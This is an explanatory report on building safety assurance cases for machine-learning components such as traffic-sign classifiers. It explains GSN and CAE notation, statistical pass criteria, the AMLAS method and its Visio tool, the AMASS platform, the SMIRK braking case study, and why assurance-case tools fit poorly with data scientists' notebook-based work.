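# Assurance-case tools and the data scientists who assure machine-learning components

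## What is an assurance case, and what must an ML component contribute to it?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated environment. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Standards and regulations in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, 2025). The first global rules for fully autonomous driving also take a safety-case approach (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted them in June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The draft version asked manufacturers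 for a structured case with claims, arguments and supporting evidence (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

Many systems that need an assurance case now contain a machine-learning (ML) component. This component consists of a part that learns its behaviour from data and the processing immediately before and after it. Safety engineers, who analyse how the whole system could cause harm, usually own the assurance case. Data scientists, who prepare the data and train and test the ML component, know most about whether it works, so the case needs knowledge from both groups.

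### The parts of the argument

The most widely cited definition of the parts of an assurance case comes from the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), by the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association. The standard defines an argument as a connected series of claims that together establish one overall claim. Whoever writes the argument breaks the overall claim into subclaims, and breaks those down again, until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support directly.

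Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents this hierarchy as a diagram. The main alternative is Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE). The table lists each part's name in both notations, with examples from a car that uses a classifier to read traffic signs.

| Part | What it does | In GSN | In CAE | Traffic-sign example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Makes a statement that someone could dispute | Goal | Claim | The classifier reads a speed limit as higher than it is, without a warning, in fewer than 0.2% of images |
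| Strategy | Explains how the subclaims support the claim above them | Strategy | Argument | Treat each dangerous kind of misreading separately |
| Context | Fixes the scope or the meaning of a claim | Context | "Other" node | Public roads in Germany |
| Assumption | Stands without support | Assumption | Unsupported claim | The hazard analysis found every dangerous misreading |
| Justification | Gives the reason for a choice | Justification | Side-claim (roughly) | Why 0.2% is low enough |
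| Evidence | Supports a claim directly | Solution | Evidence | Report of a test on 100,000 labelled images |

*Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) treats GSN and CAE as differing mainly in terminology. That is close enough for most purposes, though *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) lists one practical difference: GSN lets authors split a large argument into modules and CAE does not. The match between GSN justifications and CAE side-claims is also loose. A side-claim explains why the subclaims or the evidence are enough, but it is itself a claim and so may need its own support. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) omits many side-claims for brevity, with the warning that a real application would have to spell them out.

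Two of GSN's rules are important for ML. First, a solution is only a reference, such as "sign test report, version 3", and makes no claim, so somebody must write down the claim that a test result supports before the result can go in the diagram. Second, a context applies to everything beneath it. If the case for the car covers public roads in Germany, so does every claim about the classifier further down, even if the person who ran the tests didn't know it.

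None of this ensures that an argument is sound. The working group states that GSN only documents what the author asserts, and that readers have to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

### From a misread sign to a test result

Suppose the car's camera films the road, the classifier identifies each sign's type, and the car sets its speed accordingly. If the classifier reads a 30 sign as a 60, the car may drive down a residential street at twice the limit. Paterson and colleagues give this confusion as an example of an unsafe classification failure.

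The analysis starts with the whole car, and the safety engineer must decide how often such an error is tolerable. For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues first ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver, and then consider how many signs a car meets in that distance. The camera supplies many frames of each sign, so the car has several chances to recognise it. Top speed and worst-case braking determine how far away the car must be when it recognises the sign. From these factors, they derive a requirement for the component that the detector must find the stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

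*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) also uses a stop sign, but with a much stricter figure. The probability that the component misses the sign without raising a warning must be at most 0.2%. Both figures are illustrations. The right figure can't be determined from the classifier alone, because it depends on the rest of the car. A 5% miss rate per frame can be acceptable if the rest of the car combines many frames, and a far smaller one may be unacceptable if it doesn't.

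The arithmetic of Kläs and colleagues also applies to the speed-limit sign, where the dangerous error is a reading that is too high. The claim is that this error occurs without a warning in fewer than 0.2% of images. They require 99.99% confidence in the claim and assume a test set of 100,000 images. A classifier exactly at the limit would make about 200 of these errors on average, but 199 errors would not be a pass, because a classifier slightly over the limit could get that result by luck. The classifier must make fewer than 149 errors to pass, so that one at or over the limit would pass no more than about once in 10,000 tests.

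So the evidence at the bottom of the branch is a report of, for example, "112 dangerous misreadings in 100,000 images". An ordinary accuracy score would not work because it counts a 60 read as a 30 the same as a 30 read as a 60, and the first error belongs to a different hazard (a car that slows down for no reason, with traffic behind it).

The calculation also takes for granted that the test images are a representative sample of the intended roads, that their labels are correct, and that the car never leaves those roads. Kläs and colleagues relax the last of these. A car from Germany can cross into France, and signs can get a new design. No one can test the classifier representatively on everything outside its scope, so they assume the worst, which is that it always fails there. If *p*<sub>test</sub> is the upper bound on the error rate from the test and *p*<sub>out</sub> is the share of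 uses outside the scope, then

*p*<sub>fail</sub> ≤ *p*<sub>test</sub> × (1 − *p*<sub>out</sub>) + *p*<sub>out</sub>

With *p*<sub>out</sub> at 0.0005, the test has to show an error rate below about 0.0015 instead of 0.002. On 100,000 images, that allows little more than 100 errors, so the report with 112 would now probably fail, although the classifier hasn't changed. A data scientist can't measure *p*<sub>out</sub> on a test set. In the example, it comes from records of where the fleet has driven and how often signs change, and Kläs and colleagues expect that estimating it will usually take expert judgement as well.

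### Why ordinary software is different

Engineers write a detailed specification for a conventional program and check the code against it. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) points out that in ML, training data take the place of that specification. Nobody can write down the correct output for every possible picture of a street, but one can write a kind of contract, which requires that for every input *i* that meets a set of assumptions *A*, the output of the system *M* meets a set of guarantees *G*.

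*A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) for all *i*

For the sign classifier, *A* might include a minimum size for the sign in the image, and *G* might require that the reported limit is never higher than the real one. Burton argues that nobody can prove this for all inputs in a realistic system. The safety argument therefore has to rest on measured failure rates as evidence that violations are rare enough.

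This fits poorly with established practice. Kläs and colleagues explain that existing safety standards set no probability targets for software because software doesn't fail at random: the same input in the same state always gives the same output. Strictly, that is also true of a trained classifier. They argue for using probabilities anyway because a learned component will very likely still contain faults after testing, and good methods exist for estimating how often those faults will show up in use.

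The estimate is only as good as the sample, though. Burton observes that failures of ML models are not spread evenly over the inputs, and that nobody knows exactly how often each kind of input occurs on the road. If the classifier fails mostly in fog, a test set with too little fog will underestimate its failure rate. To support a claim about where the classifier fails, Paterson and colleagues want verification data that deliberately over-represent difficult conditions, such as fog combined with low light and a partly hidden sign. Kläs and colleagues make a claim about how often it fails, so they need a representative sample, and their pass mark is meaningless without one. A data scientist who doesn't know which claim a test is for can easily build the wrong dataset.

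Changes also have wider effects than they do in most software. In the worked example of Paterson and colleagues, the developers discover that their images come from Germany while the car will drive in Britain, so they remove the irrelevant signs. They also discard some of their speed-limit signs, because they have too many, and add synthetic images of heavy rain, because they have too few. Each edit, however minor it looks, produces a new training set, and training on it produces a new model, which may behave differently even on signs that the edit never touched. The old test report then describes a model that is no longer in the car, and every claim that rests on the report loses its support until someone repeats the test. Moving a finished model to the car's own computer can have the same effect, because the conversion may store the model's numbers at lower precision. Paterson and colleagues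 therefore rerun the verification on the target hardware.

### Who needs what from whom

The safety engineer handles the hazards and the system-level argument, while the data scientist handles the data, the model and the tests. Jöckel and colleagues describe assuring the ML component as commonly the data scientist's responsibility, but the data scientist cannot do it alone. Paterson and colleagues, who present AMLAS, a staged method for building an ML component's safety case, insist that safety claims only make sense relative to a particular system and environment.

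The data scientist needs to know from the safety engineer which misreadings are dangerous, how rare they must be, with what confidence that must be shown, and on which roads and in what weather the requirement applies. It also helps to know how the rest of the car uses the output, because the tolerable error rate was derived from that.

In return, the safety engineer needs to know the exact model and dataset behind a score. The score should come with an account of how the team collected and labelled the images, the conditions in which the classifier fails, and any assumptions made in testing about the camera and the car's computer. Paterson and colleagues also require that verification be independent of development. The developers may use one set of test data to choose between candidate models, but they must not have access to the verification data until they consider a model fit for release.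 This separation may be hard to arrange on a small team.

Some of the work belongs to neither role alone. One of Paterson and colleagues' requirements for a stop-sign detector is that it place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Detectors are usually scored on how much the predicted box overlaps with the correct one in the image, so somebody has to show that a large enough overlap guarantees a position error within 1.2 metres. That takes knowledge of both the road and the model. A team that applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment doses for sepsis, also found it a significant challenge to define the scope and safety requirements. Clinicians, ML developers and safety engineers had to work out together what an unsafe treatment was and how the model's output could lead to one.

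### Notebooks, and the gap

Data scientists do much of their share of this work in notebooks, which are documents that open in a web browser and combine text, executable code and the code's output. Jupyter Notebook is the best known. A notebook for the sign classifier might contain a paragraph on the purpose of the test, a few lines of Python that load the model and the images, a table of which signs the model confused with which, and a chart of errors by weather. The data scientist can change a line, run it again and see the new result directly underneath, which helps when they use each result to decide what to try next. Jöckel and colleagues add that notebooks move easily between users and operating systems, support languages popular with data scientists, such as Python and R, and make an analysis easier to understand and reproduce because they include the code. These advantages don't settle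 how far an assessor, the person who judges whether the case is convincing, can rely on a notebook.

The safety engineer usually builds the assurance case in a dedicated tool, designed mainly for arguments about whole systems. Jöckel and colleagues write that data scientists commonly have to assure the ML component but are seldom familiar with these tools, and that in 2023 they knew of no tool that helped data scientists create the evidence in their everyday working environment. This description of the field introduces pyAC, their own notebook framework, and is not based on a survey or measurement. In practice, the claim about misread speed limits is in one program and the count of 112 errors is in another, so unless something connects the two, a person has to copy the number across by hand every time the model changes.

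## What do existing assurance-case tools do, and for whom were they built?

Any drawing program will do for a small argument. The case for a whole car, however, has to bring together hazard analyses, requirements, design models, test results and records from the road, most of which change while engineers are still building the car. Dedicated assurance-case tools are built to keep this material in order. Denney and Pai set out what such a tool should do in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*. They are developers of AdvoCATE, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center that they and their colleagues have used on real unmanned aircraft systems.

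### Drawing, filling in and checking an argument

The basic function of these tools is to edit GSN or CAE diagrams. The author places claims, strategies and evidence in boxes, connects them, and links the boxes to separate documents. In the case for the traffic-sign car, the evidence box would link to the sign test report, and a context box higher up would link to the description of German roads. A plain link lets a reader open the report, but the tool can't detect whether the report lists 112 errors or 1,120.

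Many tools offer little beyond this. Denney and Pai write that existing tools mostly leave authors to build their arguments by hand. De la Vara, Ruiz and Blondelle, in *Assurance and Certification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call ASCE arguably the main commercial tool and say that it concentrates on writing the case, with limited automation. Citing surveys by Maksimov and colleagues, they add that most assurance-case tools are open source and still need to mature. Both groups were developing their own tools and so had a reason to find gaps in others, though they agree on where the gaps are. The assessment by de la Vara and colleagues dates from around 2019.

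Automation could help authors use argument patterns, which are templates of claims with blanks, such as "the classifier does not read {sign} as a higher limit". For twelve speed limits, an author who copies and pastes has to fill in the blank twelve times and can easily leave the wrong sign in one copy. AdvoCATE can fill in the blanks from data about the system. The pattern may still be wrong for that system, though, and Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

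AdvoCATE also works from a formal definition of a well-formed argument. This lets it check properties of the diagram and show only the part a user asks for, which helps when reviewing a very large one. Such a check can find a claim with nothing beneath it, but it can't determine whether 100,000 test images represent German roads, because that isn't a fact about the diagram. Denney and Pai's process therefore includes a step in which somebody analyses the argument for counter-evidence and "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a step, and whoever wrote the argument then repairs it. Denney and Pai hypothesise that automation will save time and prevent badly formed arguments. Their use of AdvoCATE on real aircraft shows only that its developers and their colleagues can work with it.

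Other tools tie the argument to an engineering model of the system. The software company Obeo built such an extension for Capella, an open-source program for designing systems. The research institute IRT SystemX commissioned it as part of Confiance.ai, a programme that develops methods and tools for putting AI into safety-critical systems. The designer first models what the system's users need to accomplish and what information passes between the activities involved. The designer then writes down properties of that information and combines them into conditions on each activity, which amount to a kind of contract. For the sign classifier, one property might be that the limit it sends to the speed control is never higher than the limit on the sign. The designer then draws a GSN argument in the same program to explain why the property holds, and can export the model and argument as a Word document.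 The extension was developed with ML in mind, but it suits the person who models the system. Obeo's account describes the company's own product, quotes a satisfied partner and reports no trial.

### AMASS and its industrial case studies

The European project AMASS tried to combine these functions in one open-source platform. De la Vara and colleagues explain that most earlier tools handled a single activity, such as modelling the system or writing the argument, so information could get lost or become inconsistent between tools. They also found that managing evidence probably had the least dedicated support. Companies kept evidence in general document and version-control systems, and some used spreadsheets.

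The platform joins three existing programs: OpenCert for assurance cases, evidence and compliance with standards; CHESS for modelling systems; and EPF Composer for describing work processes. De la Vara and colleagues say it is intended for managers, engineers (including safety and security engineers) and assessors, but don't mention data scientists.

Companies in aerospace, avionics, automotive, railway and industrial automation tried the platform in 11 case studies covering 24 usage scenarios. None of the published study or scenario titles mentions a learned component. In one study, Schneider Electric used the platform for devices that carry out commands in electrical substations. The team entered a safety standard and a security standard into the platform and selected the parts that applied. The platform generated a skeleton argument that the device complied with them. The team then attached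 evidence such as the validation plan, reused some of it from other projects, and tracked which requirements it had met.

Eight of the 11 studies used the assurance-case editor, and eight used evidence management. Only one used impact analysis, which traces what a change affects. This would be among the most useful functions for an ML component, since every retraining is a change. Each team chose the functions that suited its own scenario, so the low figure doesn't show that impact analysis worked badly.

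Afterwards, the practitioners listed 31 different main benefits and 22 improvements they wanted. The most common benefit, named in six studies, was the ability to model a system with assurance in mind. Among the improvements, usability and interoperability with other tools each came up in seven of the 11 studies, and at least one of the two came up in ten. De la Vara and colleagues suggest that the usability problems may come from screens that the underlying Eclipse software generates automatically. The interoperability complaints arose partly because the platform didn't yet connect to tools that companies already had, such as those for system modelling.

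These counts show where complaints clustered but not how serious they were. The project collected the feedback without a standard questionnaire, the practitioners had access to several versions of the platform, and nobody compared it with another tool. The practitioners were experienced engineers and managers who had received training and could ask the developers questions at any time. If they found the platform hard to use, someone who has never built an assurance case is unlikely to find it easier. This is only an inference, because the feedback came from engineers, assurance managers, assessors and certifiers.

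De la Vara and colleagues rated the platform at technology readiness level 5, meaning its users had validated it in a relevant environment but it was not yet a mature product. By October 2019 the project had released three versions and was preparing another.

### AMLAS: an argument for the component alone

These tools start from the whole system. AMLAS, the method of Paterson and colleagues and the source of the worked sign-detector example, covers only the ML component. In each of its six stages, the team produces a set of artefacts and then uses them to fill in an argument pattern. The table follows the 2025 journal version.

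| Stage | Main artefacts | Main claim of the argument pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the component; safety requirements for the component | The component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | ML safety requirements; results of validating them | Development of the model satisfies the component's safety requirements |
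| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification datasets; log of how the team generated the data; validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | The model; development log; internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | Justification of the verification data; verification results | The model satisfies each ML safety requirement |
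| 6. Deployment | Log of deployment assumptions; platform specification and validation report; integration test plan and results | The component still satisfies its safety requirements once it is in the system |

An AMLAS case has 36 artefacts, lettered A to JJ. Twelve are the six patterns and the six finished arguments. The other 24 are descriptions, requirements, datasets, logs, reports and the model itself, so most of the work of an AMLAS case is done outside the diagram.

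The six arguments form a branching structure. The claim from scoping splits into a development branch and a deployment branch. The development branch leads to the ML safety requirements, each of which has its own copy of the verification argument, with test results at the bottom. The arguments about data and learning attach to the side of this branch and give reasons for confidence in the dataset and model that it takes as context. A good test result can therefore be in the right place but provide little support if the argument about the data is poor.

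**Scoping and requirements.** Scoping produces requirements that don't depend on any particular technology, such as the 95% detection rate for stop signs. Another is that the probability of reporting a stop sign where there is none must be below 1% in each frame. The team must then turn these into requirements that a data scientist can test. In the example, Paterson and colleagues set a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a common score for object detectors that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real and how well its boxes fit. They say that a single threshold can rarely define safe performance. With a combined score, for example, fewer false alarms can make up for more missed signs. The team must therefore also show that a detector with this score meets all the original requirements. One question that Paterson and colleagues leave open is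 how to define precise metrics for safety.

The detector must also be robust, which means it must reach the same score in difficult conditions. The example lists four settings each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to the sign.

The team checks that the data are relevant to the intended use, accurately labelled, balanced between classes, and complete, meaning they cover the conditions in the robustness requirement. Completeness quickly becomes difficult. The levels in the example give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and although the requirement asks only for the viable ones, a team would still struggle to photograph them all. Balance can also take some judgement. Images of certain wildlife warning signs were rare in the example, so the developers merged those signs into a single class. This is harmless only if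 the car should react to all of them in the same way.

**Learning.** Training involves chance, so it yields many different models, several of which may pass the internal tests. Paterson and colleagues suggest plotting missed signs against false detections. The team then chooses from the models for which neither number can fall without the other rising. Which of these is best depends on how the car reacts to each error, so the data scientist can't identify it from the plot. The team records the reason for its choice in the development log, which is the argument pattern's only evidence for three separate claims, namely that the type of model, its parameters and the development process were all appropriate. Support for these claims therefore depends on how carefully the team recorded its reasons at the time, whereas a safety engineer could check a test score against a limit.

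The pattern allows two kinds of verification evidence, tests and formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a property holds. For fog, Paterson and colleagues propose thickening the fog in the images until the score drops below 0.90. If this happens only in thicker fog than the car will normally meet, the result supports the robustness claim. Proofs can add guarantees about small changes to an image, but the methods don't yet scale to many of the networks used in industry.

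At deployment, the team lists its assumptions about the hardware, sensors, software libraries and inputs, then checks them on the real platform. Some of these assumptions need monitoring for as long as the system is in use. Paterson and colleagues mention a team that had applied AMLAS to an AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Use of the system revealed that it could classify tissue correctly but mark too little of it, a hazard the original analysis had missed, so the team returned to the hazard analysis behind stage 1.

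### The AMLAS Tool

AAIP, the University of York research programme that developed AMLAS, released a free tool for the method in May 2022 (AAIP, 2022). AAIP meant it for ML developers as well as safety engineers, so its intended audience is closer to data scientists than that of the system-level tools.

The AMLAS Tool is an add-in for Microsoft Visio, a commercial diagramming program. According to the University of York's *AMLAS Tool V1 User guide* (2022), the user starts from a template that already contains all six AMLAS stages and their arguments. Double-clicking an artefact opens a form where the user can change its description, add details and attach a file path. The artefact then appears in every argument that refers to it. This saves some repetition; for example, the ML safety requirements are used in the stages for data, learning and verification.

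The structure of the argument is mostly fixed. Users can set the number of performance and robustness requirements, remove the testing or formal verification branch, and write their own assumptions and justifications. They can't add a different kind of argument, and the University of York warns that tampering with the shapes may damage the document beyond repair. The fixed structure helps beginners by giving them a complete argument from the start, which they would find hard to design without training in GSN.

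A tracker shows the percentage of artefacts that are "instantiated" at each stage and in the whole case. An artefact counts as instantiated, and gets a dark green border, as soon as the user attaches a file path or changes the description. The tracker doesn't check the content. The report with 112 dangerous misreadings would turn its box green, as would a report with 300 or a description that said only "to be written". If the data scientist retrains the classifier and nobody changes the path, the box stays green although the report describes the old model. The tool creates the diagram automatically, which AAIP advertises as creating the safety case, but someone still has to judge whether each document supports the claim above it.

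Exporting information from the tool is harder than entering it. The first version offers limited export of the artefacts through Visio's report function, and the University of York planned fuller export to Excel and Word for the next release. In November 2025, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's official download page, *The AMLAS Tool*, still offered only the May 2022 version. That version implements an earlier edition of the method, so it presumably lacks the changes that Paterson and colleagues have since made to the deployment stage. Their 2025 article still lists practical toolsets for developers and safety engineers as future work.

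### SMIRK: a complete case for a small component

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS in full to a pedestrian emergency braking system. They believe this was the first comprehensive use of the method by anyone other than its developers. Their article came out a month before the AMLAS Tool, so it is evidence about the method but not the tool.

SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a learned detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second learned model checks whether the image looks unlike the training data, and simple rules check whether the result is physically plausible. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks. The team kept the conditions easy, with a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and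 at most one pedestrian.

The two hazards are that the car may miss a pedestrian and that it may brake for something that isn't one, which the team calls ghost braking. From these, the team developed 12 requirements for the ML component and 20 for the data, and drew up a matrix to show which data requirements supported which ML requirements. One of the 12 is an accuracy of 93% within 80 metres. Borg and colleagues took this figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance, whereas the 95% for stop signs came from an analysis of the hazards. They then checked that 93% was adequate for SMIRK, first in a feasibility study and later by testing the system.

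Reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the requirements and the data specification. In the first inspection, they found that two requirements were missing, one for the detector to recognise pedestrians of any size and one for it to recognise pedestrians of any appearance. A tracker like the AMLAS Tool's would have shown the requirements as present both before and after this discovery.

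The team scripted 4,928 simulated scenes with pedestrians and 100 with objects such as cones and spheres, about 185 GB of data in total. They used three of the simulator's eight pedestrian figures for development, two for internal testing and the other three, including the only child, for verification, so that the final test contained only figures new to the detector. To make the verification independent, it was led by engineers from the company Infotiv, who had played no part in developing the model. Another company, Semcon, led the development.

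The whole-system tests vary six factors: the pedestrian's starting point, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and the car's speed. These give 2,430 combinations. The team chose 25 scenarios that together cover every combination of values for any two factors. Another 13 scenarios test for ghost braking. This keeps the testing manageable, but the tests could miss a failure that requires three particular conditions at once.

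Borg and colleagues published a safety case with all 34 artefacts of the AMLAS edition they used, together with the code. They claim that the evidence for the ML component is sufficient, but only for the simulator, and they stress that nobody should ever put SMIRK in a real vehicle. Even in the simulator, one safeguard, the check for unfamiliar images, was highly unreliable for close-up images, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

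Borg and colleagues report that even a component for such simple conditions led to a large safety case, and that the development phase included substantial documentation. The project took two years, but that includes building SMIRK itself, so it doesn't show how long the safety case alone took. A component for real roads would need far more data and many more scenarios.

Three of their lessons concern the knowledge a team needs. Simulated data are an especially weak source of examples without pedestrians, because a simulator offers so few other objects. The formula for choosing the best model reflects decisions about which errors matter more, so the whole team has to agree on it. The usual way of scoring an object detector is so unintuitive that teams need internal training to understand it.

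For example, in one of their test images, the detector found the pedestrian, but its box overlapped with the correct one by only 30%, probably because a single visible pixel of the person had stretched the correct box. The minimum overlap was 50%, so the test counted a false positive. In the hazard analysis, a false positive means ghost braking, or braking for something that isn't there. Here a real person was in front of the car, so braking would have been right. A safety engineer who copied the test report's false-positive count into the argument about ghost braking would be using it to support the wrong claim.

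## Why are these tools hard for data scientists to use?

The tools don't cause every difficulty data scientists have with assurance cases. The false positive in the SMIRK test, for example, could mislead a safety engineer using any tool. Nobody seems to have tested the tools on data scientists, so it is hard to say how much of the difficulty the tools cause. Jöckel and colleagues assert, without measuring it, that data scientists seldom know these tools. If so, the reason may simply be that data scientists have never needed them.

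There also appears to be no direct usability study from 2025 or 2026. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) comes fairly close. It reports early tests of an assurance framework but does not truly assess usability, which would require applying the framework to several real systems. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) draws on interviews with 14 practitioners in the EU, including data scientists, but the interviews were about data quality under regulation.

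Four interview studies cover related questions, but none covers data scientists using an assurance-case tool. Two are about assurance cases. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) covers their benefits and problems, and *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) covers how people decide whether to believe one. The other two are about ML. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) covers how teams specify their data and the programs that monitor a model in use. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) examines whether safety-engineering methods could help people who manage the ethical risks of ML.

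| Study | Participants | Data scientists among them |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Nine: two software developers, two safety analysts, two assessors and three researchers | None listed |
| Diemert and colleagues | 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, with an average of 16 years in system assurance | Not reported; they give roles such as reviewer, but no job titles |
| Heyn and colleagues | Ten people who work with ML in critical systems | One data scientist and one ML model developer |
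| Rismani and colleagues | 30 people at six companies who deal with the social and ethical risks of ML | Two engineers who develop ML systems |

### Where the tools and the work don't fit

The data scientist counts dangerous misreadings in Python, but the claim that the count supports is in a diagram editor, such as Visio for the AMLAS Tool or Capella for Obeo's extension. A data scientist may have to learn a program they won't use for anything else just to add one claim about the sign classifier. Jöckel and colleagues add that some tools run on proprietary platforms, which also take some expertise to use.

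It isn't clear how much this puts people off. Four of the nine people Cheng and colleagues interviewed said the diagrams were easy to understand, and one safety analyst pointed out that GSN has only about half a dozen symbols. Of the 19 people in the study by Diemert and colleagues, 17 had used a structured notation such as GSN, and only four criticized such notations. But most of the people in these studies already worked with assurance cases, and reading a diagram is easier than drawing one.

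Assurance-case tools and notebooks also keep evidence in different forms. An evidence box in GSN refers to a document, whereas a result in a notebook comes with the code that produced it. If a reviewer wants to know how many of the 112 misreadings happened in rain, the diagram leads only to the report. If the report doesn't split the errors by weather, the reviewer has to ask the data scientist, who can find out with another line or two of code in the notebook. Zhao argues that safety evidence remains fragmented across development, but this is the motivation for a proposal to build assurance into the automated pipelines that train and release models, not a finding. Cheng and colleagues' interviewees did mention incomplete links between software artefacts, but they rated incomplete information as the least important of seven challenges.

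The pace of change is a better-documented problem. A safety engineer may update the case for milestones such as a design review, while a data scientist may retrain the sign classifier every day. Cheng and colleagues' interviewees rated managing change as the second most important challenge. They blamed it partly on poor tools and partly on companies that hadn't made the safety case part of software development. Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2019), in *System Safety Practice*, cite a survey of 97 practitioners that also found too little tool support for tracing the effects of a change.

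These complaints come mainly from people who work on conventional safety-critical systems. Daily retraining should make the problem worse, though perhaps by less than it seems. Most retrained models are experiments that nobody will install in a car, and only a candidate for release needs a complete assurance case. Under AMLAS, the developers don't get the verification images before a model reaches that stage, so they couldn't rerun the final test every day even if the tool made it easy.

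Another mismatch is between the guidance the tools offer and the guidance data scientists need. An argument pattern tells its user what to claim, for example that the sign images are accurately labelled and cover the expected weather. The data scientist needs to know how to find the wrong labels among 100,000 images and how to measure whether there is enough rain. Six of the ten people Heyn and colleagues interviewed said that they lacked requirements for the variety of the data or criteria for its completeness. One recalled a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. The interviews are good evidence that teams lack this guidance, but they don't show that the tools are at fault, because data scientists would lack it without the tools too.

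Finally, the two groups can mean different things by the same word, such as "confidence". A sign classifier may give its reading of a single image a confidence of 0.97. The 99.99% confidence that Kläs and colleagues require is statistical and applies to the whole test. For Diemert and colleagues, confidence is how strongly people believe the argument, and 13 of their 19 participants disliked methods that turn this into a number. If a data scientist writes "confidence: 0.97" in an evidence box, a safety engineer could take it in any of these senses. A functional safety manager told Heyn and colleagues: "We say confidence, that's really important. But what can actually go wrong here?"

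Some of the pyAC team had already published a paper on a common testing vocabulary for software engineers and data scientists, so they evidently saw the lack of one as a problem. Participants in the study by Rismani and colleagues also said that risk assessment goes more slowly without a common language. They gave the example of sociologists thinking about harm while engineers think about failure, which differs from the misunderstanding over "confidence". Nobody has counted how often such confusions lead to a wrong claim in an assurance case.

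### One label audit, two routes

Suppose the data scientist suspects that some of the 100,000 test images are mislabelled. An automatic check compares each label with the classifier's prediction and flags 400 images where the two clearly disagree. A person looks at these and finds 60 wrong labels. In six of these cases, the sign shows a speed limit of 60 but the label says 30. The classifier had read these six signs correctly, but the test had counted them as dangerous misreadings, so correcting the labels reduces the number of dangerous misreadings from 112 to 106. The numbers are invented, but Jöckel and colleagues demonstrate pyAC with a similar check on traffic-sign labels.

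With a diagram tool, the data scientist exports the list of wrong labels from the notebook and writes a short report that names the dataset, the model and the method. They file the report, and then either they or the safety engineer adds an evidence box that links to it. The sign test report needs a new version too, because it still gives the count as 112.

When the team retrains the classifier, its predictions change, so the check flags different images and may turn up more wrong labels. To keep the case up to date, someone has to export, write, file and link everything again.

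In a notebook, the data scientist loads the new model and reruns the check, which updates the flagged images, counts and charts. People still have to look at any newly flagged images and decide whether the new result supports the claim. If the safety engineer keeps the car's assurance case in a diagram tool, the result also has to get into that tool. So the notebook mainly saves exporting and rewriting, which could be a lot of work for a team that retrains often. But Jöckel and colleagues don't measure how long their version takes or compare it with using a diagram tool.

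### Is it really the tools?

Some of the difficulties affect engineers as well as data scientists. The engineers who tried the AMASS platform complained about its usability. Diemert and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Törner and Öhman in which engineers at Swedish car companies expected safety cases to mean extra work, because a safety case doesn't replace any other task. Cheng and colleagues' interviewees rated finding their way around a large case as the biggest challenge. A data scientist who writes only the branch about the sign classifier would have less trouble with this than the safety engineer who has to manage the whole car.

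Six of the nine interviewees still said it was worth looking for tool support, and the two assessors said that cases built with tools were usually easier to review. So the experts' complaints are a reason to improve the tools, but only a comparison of the two groups could show whether data scientists find them harder to use than safety engineers do.

**Training.** Data scientists may not know how to write an assurance case. Cheng and colleagues' interviewees rated the special skills needed to write a convincing case as the third most important challenge. This ranking is rough because the published averages suggest that only seven of the nine interviewees filled in the rating survey. The interviewees also said that companies in sensitive industries share few real examples, so beginners have little to learn from. One participant told Diemert and colleagues that engineering courses don't usually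 teach assurance cases.

Similar signs appear in ML. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, write that practitioners rarely adopt established hazard-analysis methods for products with ML components. They cite the methods' dependence on highly experienced experts and the slow, laborious work involved. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that bringing ML into line with safety-engineering standards will require changes in training, as well as in research and engineering practice. Neither publication provides direct evidence about assurance-case tools.

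If training is the main problem, moving the tool into Python will help less than people might hope. A data scientist who writes "the classifier is 99.8% accurate" as a safety claim in a diagram will probably write the same thing in a notebook. The claim would be poor in either place because it counts all misreadings together. Ready-made claims might help if somebody checks that they fit the car.

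**Requirements.** Data scientists may also lack testable safety requirements. One of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees cited a requirement that images contain a road, which does not specify what properties the road should have. Three interviewees said they struggled to specify training data because the intended operating conditions were unclear. Five said that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for developing ML models. One of them explained that ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles, gives failure rates for hardware but only a process to follow for software.

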